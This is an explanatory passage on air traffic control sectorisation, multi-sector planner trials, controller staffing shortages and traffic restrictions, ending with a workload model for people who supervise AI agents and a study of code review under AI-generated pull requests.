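According to Gianazza, flow managers build their schedules from a small number of typical configurations, stored in a database, that suit typical traffic. Controllers know those sectors well. A program that searches all 12 million configurations at Aix may choose a grouping that it calculates to be better balanced but that no one on shift has worked for months.

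Supervisors also know their controllers. Bloem and colleagues left the choice of individual controllers out of their algorithm because skill and personality are hard to quantify, but a supervisor can still enter some facts about controllers as restrictions. For example, if a trainee needs an hour on a particular sector, the supervisor can remove every configuration that would interrupt the training.

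It is difficult to judge a program by comparing its choices with supervisors' choices, because supervisors also disagree with each other. Yang, in *Dynamic sectorisation over the West End region of UK airspace*, tested two methods on seven elementary sectors for NATS, the British air traffic control company. One solved each period separately and changed the sectors erratically. The other, a greedy method that penalised a change more heavily if another had just taken place, was much steadier. Over one week, the first method matched the configurations used 9 percent of the time and the second about 15 percent. For a single day, the figures were 17 and 34 percent. Yang pointed out that many of the configurations that didn't match were similar to the real ones, and that another supervisor might have chosen differently. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the programs' choices were bad,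 but no controllers worked traffic in the sectors they chose.

### What centres use

The optimisers described here were research programs when their designers published these results. Tools in or near operational use leave the decision to people. Supervisors use the SESAR Joint Undertaking's grouping tool to plan the day's sectors and staff. At Maastricht, planners use the Sector Opening Table Architect. According to ATC Network's *Big Data to Improve Capacity Planning and ATM Efficiency*, it uses analysis of past days to inform later plans, and planners, control room staff and analysts can attach comments to a schedule. The centre planned to add controllers' workload reports, weather data and records of traffic that had arrived unexpectedly or in bunches.

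## One planner for several sectors

Opening schemes are usually based on two controllers for every open sector. If one planner could serve two executive controllers, two sectors would need three people instead of four. At Maastricht, where each open sector needs 3.3 controllers on shift to staff both positions and cover breaks, the figure would fall to about 2.5.

Researchers use the name multi-sector planner for two quite different jobs. A shared planner does the second controller's work for several executives at once, such as agreeing levels with neighbouring sectors and checking each flight's entry and exit. An area planner watches the forecast for a group of sectors 30 to 60 minutes ahead and reroutes individual flights before any sector gets too full or too complicated, rather than changing the opening scheme. At 480 knots those flights are still 240 to 480 miles away, one and a half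 to three times the length of the 156-mile example sector.

### Shared planners and area planners in simulation

Willems and colleagues tried both jobs in their FAA experiment with 30 controllers, using the equipment that American centres already had. The controller under study worked alongside executives for a northern and a southern sector, as another executive, an "upstream" planner or an airspace coordinator. The upstream planner did a planner's work and also had duties covering several sectors. The airspace coordinator planned across the sectors and passed any changes to the executives.

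Controllers put more effort into finding conflicts when they worked as executives, and looked for direct routes when they worked as coordinators in the same seat. The upstream planners described earlier had three sources of information to read and turned back to immediate traffic when workload was high, whereas the coordinators took nearly all their information from the radar display.

In questionnaires, the controllers preferred a coordinator who worked through the executives to a planner who gave instructions to aircraft directly. They expected the coordinator to improve safety, spread the workload more evenly and interfere less, but none of them had done the job outside the simulator. Willems and colleagues concluded that existing control rooms could accommodate a coordinator, but that the position would need planning software to be fully effective.

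NASA supplied such software the following year. In *An Evaluation of Two Multi-Sector Planner Concepts*, Lee, Prevôt and colleagues (2006) tested a shared planner and an area planner, each in a separate week with a different team of five. Each team also worked a baseline in which ordinary pairs of executive and planner had the advanced software. Both forms were workable, with no apparent harm to safety or efficiency, and the workload ratings suggested that one planner could cover several sectors and distribute the work better.

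NASA went on to develop the area form. Smith, Lee and colleagues report in *A Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Multi-Sector Planning Operations* that the 2006 results favoured it. The evidence is thin, because two teams in different weeks could easily differ for reasons unrelated to the planner's job. Planners in both forms also passed much of their rerouting to sectors further upstream, where the aircraft still were. It remained unclear whether controllers there would accept the extra work for someone else's benefit.

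### Why sharing an assistant is hard

Deadlines plausibly explain the FAA result. A planner who sees a conflict five minutes away and a better route for a flight 30 minutes away will deal with the conflict first, and in heavy traffic new conflicts keep appearing. An area planner is less likely to be drawn away from longer-term planning because the job doesn't include immediate traffic.

Sharing a planner also makes executives wait longer. In the simple queueing model used earlier, if one sector keeps its planner busy 40 percent of the time, an executive who needs the planner waits two-thirds of a task length on average. If the planner serves two such sectors, and so is busy 80 percent of the time, the average wait rises to four task lengths.

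Sharing a planner saves some work if the two sectors have a common boundary. When each sector has its own planner, the two planners make four checks on a flight that crosses both sectors, one at entry to and one at exit from each sector. A single planner can skip the two checks at the shared boundary. If every flight crosses both sectors, the entry and exit work halves, the planner is busy 60 percent of the time, and the average wait is one and a half task lengths. This is still more than twice the wait for a planner with one sector.

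One planner therefore suits sectors that feed each other, such as the two halves of a sector split across the traffic flow. Sharing a planner between two stacked sectors full of level traffic would save almost no coordination, because few flights cross between them. The calculations assume that requests from the two executive controllers arrive independently. If the same wave of traffic reaches both sectors together, peak waits will be longer.

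### Kansas City with and without area planners

In 2009 NASA tested the area planner on a larger scale, with seven high sectors in the eastern half of the Kansas City centre. NASA wanted to find out whether area planning needed a new position or whether existing control room staff could do it with the right tools.

Without the new position, a traffic manager and a supervisor planned for the seven sectors, and one executive worked each sector. The new arrangement added four area planners, two for the seven sectors and two for neighbouring airspace. The planners had tables that forecast each sector's load and complexity in 15-minute steps, graphs that forecast them minute by minute, and software that showed how proposed reroutes would change the forecast. The traffic manager had the same tools in both arrangements, so the comparison measures the effect of the extra people rather than the technology.

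In the larger team, the supervisor dealt with the next 30 minutes, the area planners with the period from 30 to 60 minutes, and the traffic manager with anything beyond 45. The area planners concentrated on the first half of their period. In the smaller team, the traffic manager took everything beyond 30 minutes. A planner sent each finished reroute to the executive working the aircraft, who reviewed it and sent it to the aircraft by text message. For changes more than 30 minutes away, planners could skip the executive and message the aircraft directly, which is similar to the arrangement that controllers in the FAA study had liked less.

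Smith and colleagues wrote eight situations, each intended to overwhelm the sectors unless someone intervened upstream. Four had uneven traffic at one and a half times the normal level, and four had normal traffic with moving thunderstorms. They ran each situation once with the area planners and once without. Each run lasted 75 minutes and included more than 1,000 aircraft. They also ran all eight by computer with no human intervention, to show how bad the problems would have become.

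Every three minutes the executives rated their workload from 1 to 6:

| | Without area planners | With area planners |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 3.09 | 2.82 |
| Conflicts per run, heavy traffic | 119 | 103 |
| Conflicts per run, storms | 68 | 57 |
| Rerouted aircraft that still entered storms | 81 of 298 | 51 of 289 |
| Extra miles per flight, heavy traffic | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Extra miles per flight, storms | 27.3 | 25.2 |

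The drop in workload was statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a point, and the ratings were moderate in both arrangements. The conflicts are pairs of aircraft that the software predicted would pass too close, typically within 12 minutes, not actual losses of separation. With only four pairs of runs for each kind of situation, the reductions in conflicts fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.07 in heavy traffic and p < 0.10 in storms). Distance flown did not differ significantly.

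Storm avoidance gave the clearest result. The team with area planners issued slightly fewer lateral reroutes to threatened aircraft, 488 instead of 525, but more of them worked. Planning positions issued 165 of these reroutes, compared with 129 without area planners, and the share that kept aircraft out of the storms was 92 percent instead of 84 percent. The executives issued 323 reroutes instead of 396, and Smith and colleagues thought the lighter load helped them choose better ones. Unlike real pilots, the simulated pilots never asked to go around a storm, so the figures measure the quality of the planning, not how many aircraft would fly into storms in practice.

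The researchers also added up the number of aircraft above each sector's limit in the heavy-traffic runs, as forecast at different times ahead:

| Forecast made | No intervention | Without area planners | With area planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes ahead | 35 | 29 | 12 |
| 45 minutes ahead | 92 | 63 | 47 |
| 30 minutes ahead | 232 | 161 | 92 |
| 15 minutes ahead | 308 | 116 | 48 |
| 1 minute ahead | 352 | 111 | 45 |

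In forecasts made one minute ahead, which nearly match the actual traffic, the smaller team had removed 68 percent of the overload and the area planners another 19 percent. Existing staff with the new tools achieved most of the improvement. The rows do not fairly test how forecasts improve closer to the time, because a forecast made an hour ahead during a 75-minute run mostly covers traffic after the run has ended.

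Smith and colleagues found four of the five differences between the two teams statistically significant. Their test treats every count as independent, but a sector that stays too full for ten minutes is counted ten times. The storm result has a milder version of the same problem, because one plan may move a whole stream of aircraft. Nearly all the measures point the same way, so the gains are probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published significance levels suggest.

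The simulation had two sessions with different participants, and the published results come only from the second. During the first, Smith and colleagues had seen that changes to training and procedures could improve the data. It was reasonable to prefer the second session for that reason, but the comparison then rests on one group of ten people, and the paper does not show whether the first group benefited as much.

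The experiment also did not compare area planners with other uses of the same people. Each of the seven sectors had one executive and no planner of its own. Four extra controllers could instead have worked as ordinary planners beside the executives in the four busiest sectors. In the FAA's New York simulation, an ordinary planner lowered the executive's rating by one point in ten.

### The price in telephone calls

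With four more people planning, the number of two-person planning calls rose from 34.5 to 92.1 per run. The average call fell from 48 seconds to 36, but total call time still doubled, from about 28 minutes to about 55. Each call takes up two people, so the larger team spent nearly two person-hours per run on the telephone.

The area planners made and received most of the additional calls. The supervisor received more than twice as many calls as before, and all the additional ones came from the two local planners. These calls were short, so the supervisor spent less than 15 percent of the run on the telephone. The traffic manager's calls took up about 40 percent of the run in both arrangements. Adding planners did not reduce this load but gave the traffic manager more people to coordinate, and the traffic manager found dealing with them harder than dealing with the supervisor.

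The experiment itself caused part of this. NASA had seated the planners apart from everyone else to find out whether they could work remotely, so they had to arrange everything by telephone or data message. Participants thought planners would need far fewer calls if they shared a room with colleagues, but disagreed about which room. Planners beside the traffic managers would be easier to direct, while planners on the control room floor could speak to the executives in person and see which ones were too busy to take on a reroute.

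When the researchers asked whether a separate position had any operational benefit, nobody objected to giving its functions to existing staff. The participants liked the tools and the work but saw no need for a new job. Smith and colleagues agreed that the modest gains did not seem to justify one.

### Planning with unequal equipment

In 2010, NASA dropped the separate position and gave area planning to the traffic managers and supervisors. *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Flow-Based Trajectory Management in Mixed Equipage Airspace* (Smith, Prevot and colleagues, 2011) describes eight hour-long runs that tested whether this arrangement would still work when some aircraft could not receive text messages. The runs covered four Kansas City sectors, each with an executive and a planner controller. Depending on the run, 10, 50 or 90 percent of the aircraft had text messaging.

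Aircraft without messaging took more of the controllers' time, because the executive had to read every new route aloud and tell each crew when to change frequency. The number of aircraft was therefore a poor guide to how full a sector was, so the planning tools used a complexity figure that also took account of equipment, storms and sector size. The traffic managers started with aircraft without messaging when they rerouted traffic, which relieved the sectors most and gave airlines a reason to buy the equipment. Over the eight runs, 1,938 aircraft with messaging and 1,688 without it flew through the test sectors, although the original plans had equal numbers. Aircraft with messaging flew an average of 0.7 miles further than planned, and those without it flew 1.9 miles further.

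Executive and planner controllers reported less work as the share of aircraft equipped with messaging rose, even though more aircraft then passed through their sectors. Participants were most frustrated, and some reported being confused, in the runs where half the aircraft were equipped. Controllers had no single routine because the right way to send an instruction changed from one aircraft to the next. Seven times in the simulation, they used the wrong command for an equipped aircraft, mostly after a period of handling aircraft without messaging.

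Controllers in the same simulation accepted and carried out 1,574 of the 1,595 reroutes and other changes that colleagues sent them as requests, according to the full report, *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Multi-Sector Planning in Mixed Equipage Airspace*. Only 229 of the requests went to the four test sectors, and other controllers, not the planning team, sent 166 of those. The other 1,366 went to surrounding airspace, where retired controllers stood in for the neighbouring sectors. The high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence about whether working controllers in a busy sector would accept the same requests, which was the question left over from 2006.

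The traffic managers sent more than 13 times as many requests as the supervisors, so in practice area planning became a traffic manager's job. A senior traffic manager divided it between two colleagues by region, by type of problem or by altitude. They reported the least duplicated work when they divided it by altitude, probably because few cruising aircraft cross a level boundary, which is also why such boundaries work well for sectors. The simulation shows that the arrangement worked at all three levels of equipment, but not how much the planning contributed, because the planning tools were available in every run.

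### One planner and two executives in Europe

In Europe, by contrast, the SESAR Joint Undertaking worked on sharing planners between sectors, starting with one planner for two executives, each in charge of a separate sector. The case for sharing a planner depends on electronic flight data and "what-if" tools, which let the planner test a flight level before agreeing to it, without having to follow one sector closely enough to work out the answer by eye.

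The eATM Portal's *ATC18 — Multi-Sector Planning En-route*, part of the website for Europe's air traffic modernisation plan, describes what changes when two sectors share a planner. The planner organises traffic for both executives, and nobody has to coordinate a flight's exit from one sector and entry to the other. The planner must still be able to coordinate with the planners of surrounding sectors. Centres also have to train controllers in the new tools and rearrange the desks, because the planner works with two executives instead of one.

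NATS prepared a trial of this arrangement for its London centre. It added planning tools to the conflict-detection tools that London's executive controllers were already using, and had teams of three work simulated traffic in several groups of London sectors. The *Final Project Report* on the trial describes it as a full-scale validation with controllers at the desks, a late stage in SESAR's testing.

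SESAR JU's *A New Multi-Sector Planner Position Improves Task Sharing* reports that tests showed more predictable flights, less fuel burnt and fewer working hours, with safety unchanged, but it gives no figures. Removing one person in four would be expected to reduce working hours, so the most important result is how much traffic the team of three could handle. On that, the summary states only that the method does not suit all sectors or all traffic levels but works in a number of sectors at "reasonably high traffic levels". In the queueing example, if the two sectors share little traffic, the planner runs out of spare time well before the executives are fully occupied, which would explain the restriction.

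The original schedule called for the first centres to use the arrangement by the end of 2016 and for full operation by the end of 2020. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists it as implemented in Israel, Italy, Norway, Poland, Romania and Sweden. A listed country might use it on a few quiet sectors or on many. The eATM Portal's *ATC18 Multi-Sector Planning En-route* (2022), in the 2022 edition of Europe's implementation plan, classes it as a local objective rather than a Europe-wide one.

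A later project went further, adding planners who each served several executives. SESAR JU's *Final Project Report* (2015) describes the project's simulation as the first of this concept in real time with software support. The researchers assessed it only qualitatively. Controllers confirmed that the arrangement could save staff and that flights should need fewer instructions on the way to their exit points, but the trial did not measure either effect.

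The same research proposes that the planner should also move the boundary between the executives' sectors to balance their workload. This should be easier than with NASA's moving boundaries in Kansas City, because the planner already knows the traffic on both sides and only two executives have to adjust. However, a planner who balances only the number of aircraft could make the sectors harder to work, as NASA's algorithms did.

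Another SESAR project combines the shared planner with coordination by exception. According to the eATM Portal, this replaces coordination by procedure, so controllers contact each other only when something unusual comes up instead of agreeing each boundary crossing in a standard way. This spares the planner more routine calls, but it brings back the weakness of letters of agreement, which is that if a controller forgets to coordinate an exception, the flight looks like normal traffic.

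### What the planner no longer knows

A planner with one executive hears every instruction the executive gives, but a planner with two executives has two frequencies to follow. If each is in use 40 percent of the time, as in the busy New York runs, and the two are independent, both are in use at once for 16 percent of the time. A planner who can follow only one voice at a time then misses a fifth of what is said on them, and time spent on the telephone adds to the loss. The missed calls may include one that shows a plan will not work, such as a crew reporting that they cannot reach a level in time.

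A shared planner also catches fewer mistakes, because one who has time to check only half of each executive's instructions can catch at most about half of the errors. If a planner for two sectors drifts into helping one executive, as the FAA's controllers did under load, five minutes of help leaves eight arrivals unchecked instead of four, at the usual rate of one every 75 seconds in each sector. Four of them are in the other sector, whose executive may not know that the planner is busy.

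Area planners lose more, because they never hear the executives. They see each sector as a number in a table. The NASA complexity figure accounts for storms and equipment, but not for an executive who is new to the sector, training someone or tired at the end of a shift. The supervisors who criticised the OASIS tablet named some of the same gaps. An experienced planner on the control room floor could fill some of these gaps by looking around, which is why several of NASA's participants wanted the planners there.

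The executives also know less about the planner. Executives in the 2009 simulation were willing to carry out other people's plans if the routes looked sensible, but they wanted to know each plan's purpose so that they could make small changes without defeating it. They suggested adding one word to the request, such as "traffic" or an abbreviation for weather.

Refusing a request is one of the few ways an executive can tell a distant planner that a plan was poor. In the 2010 simulation, executives in the test sectors refused ten requests, nine of them from the planner controller sitting beside them, who could ask why.

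## How staff shortages lead to combined positions and traffic restrictions

Centres that share planners between sectors arrange in advance to work with fewer people. When too few certified controllers are on shift, supervisors have to do this at short notice, regardless of traffic. They can leave planner seats empty or combine sectors. If that is not enough, the traffic manager has to let fewer aircraft into the airspace.

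### From a missing controller to a late flight

The four sectors in a row from the opening-scheme example show how this works. One sector alone can take 10 aircraft, two combined 14, three 17 and all four 20. If every open sector has a pair of controllers and a flight takes 32 minutes to cross the whole row, the capacity depends on staff like this:

| Controllers on position | Sectors open | Aircraft at once | Flights per hour |
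|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 40 | 75 |
| 6 | 3 | 34 | 64 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 53 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 38 |

Suppose 72 flights an hour are due to cross the airspace for two hours, and 48 an hour after that. Four teams can handle them all. Three teams can handle only 64 an hour, so 16 flights are waiting when the peak ends, and the queue takes another hour to clear. The last flight of the peak waits 15 minutes, and the average delay over the three hours is 7.5 minutes. The traffic manager normally holds flights on the ground or reroutes some through other sectors, which adds to the workload there.

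With six controllers, the supervisor could instead keep all four sectors open and put planners on only two. This would cause fewer delays than combining sectors, because in the FAA's simulation with radio only, adding a planner let a sector handle little more than one extra aircraft. However, two executives would have nobody checking their work. The National Academies raised a similar concern in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), warning that a shortage can leave one controller on a combined position when a second would be a sensible precaution. In the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, one tower controller was working combined positions for helicopters and airliners, although that alone does not explain the accident.

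The report could not establish how much staffing affects safety. American centres recorded 1,026 losses of separation in the 2023 financial year, down from a yearly average of 1,221 from 2017 to 2019, even though the workforce had shrunk. These figures would fit with supervisors restricting traffic when they are short of staff, which delays flights instead of adding risk. The data that could test this explanation, such as reports of close calls matched with the positions open at the time, are confidential to the FAA.

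Over the Canada Day weekend of 2025, staff shortages at Nav Canada, which runs Canadian air traffic control, caused more than 200 delays and 23 cancellations at Vancouver's airport, according to CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026). In August the airport reported another 195 delays and 100 cancellations, which it attributed to "staffing constraints" at Nav Canada. The airport's figures do not show which positions were closed.

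### How many controllers one seat needs

A seat that is open 16 hours a day needs four controllers if each spends four hours on position, and 3.2 if each spends five. Adding a planner seat for the same hours doubles the figures to eight and 6.4. Controllers spend the rest of an eight-hour shift on breaks, training and other duties, or waiting until traffic requires another position.

Covering the seat all year takes more people, because controllers have days off and leave. The National Academies describe one FAA method, which assumes that a controller works on position in 208 shifts a year. The seat is open for 5,840 hours a year, so it needs seven controllers if each spends four hours a shift on position, or 5.6 if each spends five. A sector with both seats open needs 14 or about 11 controllers.

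In September 2025 the American centres had 4,362 certified controllers against a target of 5,068, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, published in May 2026. At 14 controllers per sector, the 706 missing controllers could staff about 50 sectors for 16 hours a day. Trainees fill part of the gap by working alone on sectors where they have already qualified. With all trainees included, the centres had 5,836 people, well above the target, so total headcount is a poor guide to how many sectors a centre can open.

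Overtime covers another part of the shortage. It rose from 1.7 percent of controllers' hours in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2025, and its annual cost grew from $53 million to $259 million. The FAA says that when staff are short, it reduces traffic, orders overtime, or does both.

### Three targets

The FAA's 2026 plan lowered the target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563. About 11,000 were employed in April 2026. The shortage therefore fell from roughly 3,800, the union's figure in 2025, to about 1,600, mostly because the target was lower.

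The old target came from a model that the FAA developed with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA). The FAA's traditional model, based on the task loads described earlier, gave a lower figure. Both models estimate how many controllers a facility needs on a busy day. In most cases, they then multiply that number by an availability factor, which is the number of controllers the facility must employ for each one it needs that day.

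| | Traditional model, 2024 | Joint model, 2024 | FAA plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 12,242 | 14,633 | 12,563 |
| Availability factor | 1.82 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| Target divided by factor | 6,727 | 6,838 | 6,718 |
| Hours a year each controller is available | 1,602 | 1,367 | about 1,560 |

A full-time year has 2,087 hours, which leave and other duties reduce to 1,602 in the traditional model. Facilities operate seven days a week and controllers work five, so dividing 2,087 by 1,602 and multiplying by 7/5 gives 1.82.

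The third row is almost the same in all three columns, so the models give similar estimates of how many people a busy day needs. The traditional model's figure is only approximate, because a different method sets the targets of many facilities. With the joint model's factor of 2.14, the 2026 plan would have had a target of about 14,400. Cooper's *FAA slashes hiring target* reports that the FAA said modern staffing models and scheduling tools would let it manage with 2,000 fewer controllers. Nearly all of that reduction comes from a new estimate of how controllers spend their time, and none of it depends on tools that the FAA has yet to introduce.

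Most of the disagreement is about duties away from the radar screen, such as training colleagues and attending team meetings. The joint model allows 336 hours a year for them, based partly on what the rules and labour agreements require. The traditional model starts with 200 hours, based on time records, and assumes that 72 of those fit into quiet periods, which leaves 128. The National Academies thought 200 was probably too low and 336 probably too high. Time records miss some of this work and any training that short-staffed facilities skipped. But a model that assumes none of these duties can be done in quiet periods will overstaff some facilities.

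The committee could not validate either model, but it recommended keeping the traditional model as a baseline and adjusting it with a structured survey of local managers, as the joint model does. It also argued that the traditional model had not caused the shortage, because the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers that this model called for from 2013 to 2023. Government shutdowns and the pandemic accounted for part of the shortfall. A higher target would not have helped much in years when the FAA could not meet the existing one.

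The union, NATCA, disagreed strongly in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025), calling the traditional model the root cause of the crisis. It also claimed that more than 41 percent of certified controllers worked ten-hour days, six days a week. A controller who always did so would record 120 hours every two weeks, but the committee found 96 hours or more on only 6 percent of time sheets from late 2023 to mid-2024. Both figures can be right only if most of those controllers worked such weeks occasionally, or if overtime rose sharply in the following year.

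The controllers' union, NATCA, had no part in the 2026 plan, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. The aviation magazine FLYING reports that the union also disputes the new model.

### Could more time on position close the gap?

The FAA also claims in its plan that it could meet its targets with the controllers it has if they spent an average of five hours of each eight-hour shift controlling traffic. This average, known as time on position, fell from 4.68 hours in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. The claim is true of total hours. At five hours per shift, 11,000 controllers would cover as many hours as about 13,700 do now, and 4.6 hours would be enough to match a workforce of 12,563.

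However, many of the targets may already be based on five hours on position. Since 2017 the traditional model has raised a facility's target if its controllers would otherwise average more than five hours. In the 2024 plan this rule determined the targets for 78 percent of the busiest facilities. If the 2026 targets also use it, having controllers work five hours cannot make up for shortages at facilities where the rule sets the target. New York's approach unit had 112 certified controllers against a target of 160, so even at five hours each they would cover only 70 percent of the hours on which the target is based.

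Few facilities average close to five hours on position. In the 2024 financial year, facility averages ranged from 2.98 to 5.08 hours, so a national average of five would require nearly every facility to match the highest. Traffic peaks are part of the reason, because a facility that needs six extra controllers in the morning and again in the evening cannot always use the same six, and those it brings in have less to do between peaks. The main objection to raising the average is fatigue, because many controllers already work overtime and an extra hour on position would leave them less time to recover during the shift.

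The FAA has better evidence that it schedules people badly. Managers still write the rosters by hand, and the FAA found it "difficult to understand" why nobody had automated this. The National Academies describe the tower at Columbus, Ohio, which had enough staff by the traditional model. The FAA's scheduling software calculated that Columbus needed 139 shifts a week, but the tower scheduled 187. Employees complained of compulsory six-day weeks with nothing to do on the overtime days. The National Academies committee also found 71 facilities where overtime had risen since 2019 even though traffic had fallen and staffing had grown. It had no rosters from them, so it could not tell whether they had the same problem.

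The same software had worked at two centres, but in 2017 the FAA dropped plans to introduce it everywhere after the union objected that it had many bugs and conflicted with the labour agreement. Better rosters would probably help less at centres than at towers. Low staffing was more strongly correlated with high overtime at the 21 centres (−0.59) than at towers (−0.37), which suggests that centres use more of their overtime to cover real staffing gaps.

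### Why the gap closes slowly

Some towers and approach units have more controllers than their targets require, and a transferred controller can often qualify at a busier unit in about a year and a half. By contrast, the National Academies found no centre more than 10 percent above its target. A new centre controller takes at least 4.8 years on average to go from the first job offer to full certification. The FAA's figure of two to three years covers only training.

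The 2026 plan calls for 6,900 new trainees over three years and projects the loss of 5,307 people, 2,288 of them during academy training. It forecasts that the number of certified controllers will rise from 10,694 to only 11,312 by September 2028, about 1,250 below the 2026 target. The forecast excludes any gain from better scheduling.

Until then, the shortage will affect some places far more than others. The committee found 19 large facilities more than 15 percent below their staffing targets. They handled 27 percent of commercial flights but accounted for 40 percent of all delays. Part of that difference would exist even with full staffing, because these facilities serve the most crowded airports, where storms and full runways also cause delays.

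### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

During the American government shutdown of October and November 2025, controllers went unpaid for weeks. From 7 November the FAA made airlines cut flights at 40 of the busiest airports, at first by 4 percent and then by 6. It lifted the order on 17 November. Scripps News' *FAA chief predicts fewer air traffic control delays this summer* reports that the FAA makes such cuts to take-offs and landings when it has too few controllers for the flights.

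Percentage cuts at airports are an imprecise remedy for short-staffed sectors because they remove flights that would never have entered an overloaded sector and do not reduce overflights between other airports. But they let airlines choose which flights to cancel and warn passengers in advance, which airlines cannot do when a supervisor combines sectors at an hour's notice.

The shutdown also made the shortage worse. Cooper reports that some controllers left for steadier jobs, the FAA lost trainees, and some recruits turned down offers.

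At the most crowded airports in the north-eastern United States, an airline normally loses a slot, the right to take off or land at a set time, if it leaves the slot unused too often. Since 2023 the FAA has let airlines leave some slots unused without losing them because New York's approach unit had too few controllers. It extended this relief again in June 2026. Airlines can then run fewer flights with larger aircraft, so the number of seats falls by less than the number of flights. The union federation TTD attributes Newark's disruption in 2025 to equipment failures and a shortage of controllers at the Philadelphia unit that handles Newark's traffic.

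Controllers' complaints in 2026 also mixed the two. Giaritelli's *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (2026) reports that more than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers told a newspaper the system was at breaking point, and criticised their union as well as the FAA. They chose to come forward and make up less than 4 percent of certified controllers, so their views may not be typical. In December, Raw Story's *Insider blows whistle on 'unsustainable' air traffic control chaos under Trump* (2026) reported one unnamed controller's account of a "mass failure" of the systems that controllers rely on.

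In November 2026 a communications failure at control centres grounded aircraft across the United States. More controllers could not have kept those flights moving, but the experts cited in *FAA Ground Stop Was a Failure That Was Decades in the Making* (Kang, 2026) wanted the government to address controllers' working conditions as well as the FAA's unsteady funding.

### Canada and Europe

Canada had more than 2,100 controllers in November 2026, about 170 fewer than its target. Yet delays from staffing and airspace bottlenecks were 85 percent lower in summer 2026 than in mid-2025, according to Nav Canada's chief executive. The company had rehired more than 50 retired controllers on contract, paid extra for high-demand shifts, and stopped staff from taking accumulated time off during peak periods.

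So few people could plausibly reduce delays this much, because delays grow quickly once demand exceeds capacity. In the four-sector example, raising the capacity of the short-staffed row by 9 percent, from 64 to 70 flights an hour, would cut the total delay by more than 80 percent. All three of Nav Canada's measures put people on shift at the busiest hours, when they make the most difference. But the 85 percent is the company's own figure, and the summer of 2025 had been a bad one.

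The FAA can hire only American citizens, which limits its ability to bring in experienced people quickly. Other countries, including Australia and Qatar, recruit abroad, as John (2026) describes in *'One of the highest-stress occupations'*. The FAA has paid bonuses to keep nearly 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired, but most controllers must leave at 56.

At the Maastricht centre in the Netherlands, three absences can be enough to close a sector. The centre needs 3.3 controllers on shift per open sector, so a group with six sectors open needs about 20. If three are missing, the supervisor can fully staff only five sectors, and cannot borrow controllers licensed for the centre's other two groups. The flow manager can then ask EUROCONTROL to hold flights on the ground, possibly in another country.

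## How much work AI agents make for the people who supervise them

A person who supervises AI agents controls the traffic more directly than a control centre does, because they decide how many agents to start. To choose that number they need an estimate of how much of their own time each agent takes up. The sector equation can supply one, with its four kinds of work translated and a fifth added:

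G = Gb + τt·N/T + τr·N/P + τe·N/E + τc·c·N(N − 1)/2

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Share of the supervisor's time in use | at most 80% |
| N | Agents running at once | |
| Gb | Overhead, such as messages, meetings and deciding what to do next | 10% |
| τt, T | Time to start and close a task, and length of the task | 4 minutes, 2 hours |
| τr, P | Length of a routine check, and time between checks | 1 minute, 30 minutes |
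| τe, E | Length of an escalation, and agent-hours between escalations | 10 minutes, 8 hours |
| τc, c | Time to settle a clash, and how often any one pair of agents clashes | 10 minutes, once in 40 hours |

All the example values are invented. The escalation term was added because an agent can get stuck by itself, whereas trouble in a sector mostly comes from pairs of aircraft. Escalations therefore grow in proportion to the number of agents.

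Without counting clashes, one agent needs four minutes for starting and closing, four minutes of checks and, on average, two and a half minutes of escalations every two hours. That makes 10.5 minutes, or 8.75 percent of the supervisor's time. Eight agents take 70 percent, and the overhead brings the total to 80 percent.

Two agents clash when they change the same file, share an account, or rely on a system that one of them is altering. Eight agents make 28 pairs, which at the example's clash rate add 12 percentage points to the supervisor's workload. That brings it to 92 percent and lowers the limit to seven agents. The clash rate depends on how much the agents' work overlaps, which takes the place of sector volume in the original equation. Agents on unrelated projects hardly ever clash, however many there are.

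Changing one value at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the example | Agents at the 80% limit |
|---|---|
| None, without clashes | 8.0 |
| Each pair clashes once in 40 hours | 7.0 |
| Each pair clashes once in 8 hours | 5.3 |
| An escalation every 2 agent-hours | 4.7 |
| A check every 10 minutes | 4.5 |
| Starting and closing a task takes 20 minutes | 3.2 |
| Tasks last 8 hours and still take 4 minutes to start and close | 11.2 |

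### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers asked the same question in the early 2000s about operators who controlled several robots. They called the answer fan-out and calculated it as neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. The agent in the example needs 10.5 minutes of attention in two hours and works alone for the other 109.5, so its fan-out is 11.4.

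The formula gives 11.4 agents instead of eight because it allows the operator to be busy all the time and includes no overhead. Multiplying 11.4 by the 70 percent of time the example leaves for agents gives about eight. The formula also has no term for clashes, since it treats the robots as independent.

For some agents, the fan-out estimate may be more accurate than eight. An agent that has asked a question usually stops, whereas an aircraft keeps flying while its controller is busy. In the simple queueing model used earlier, if a supervisor is busy 80 percent of the time and tasks average two minutes, tasks wait about eight minutes on average. An agent that waits that long at every escalation and every new task loses about 8 percent of its working time, which many supervisors would accept. Late checks are more worrying because an agent that has gone wrong keeps working until someone checks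 it. Schmidt took the 80 percent limit from air traffic controllers, and it is a guess for people supervising agents.

### Starting and closing tasks

Most of the measurements come from software, where a programmer submits each change as a pull request and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests. By April 2026, AI tools were writing about 90 percent of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many as in early 2025. The company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median pull request had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

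The reviewers coped by reading less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a person commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Automated review grew from 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

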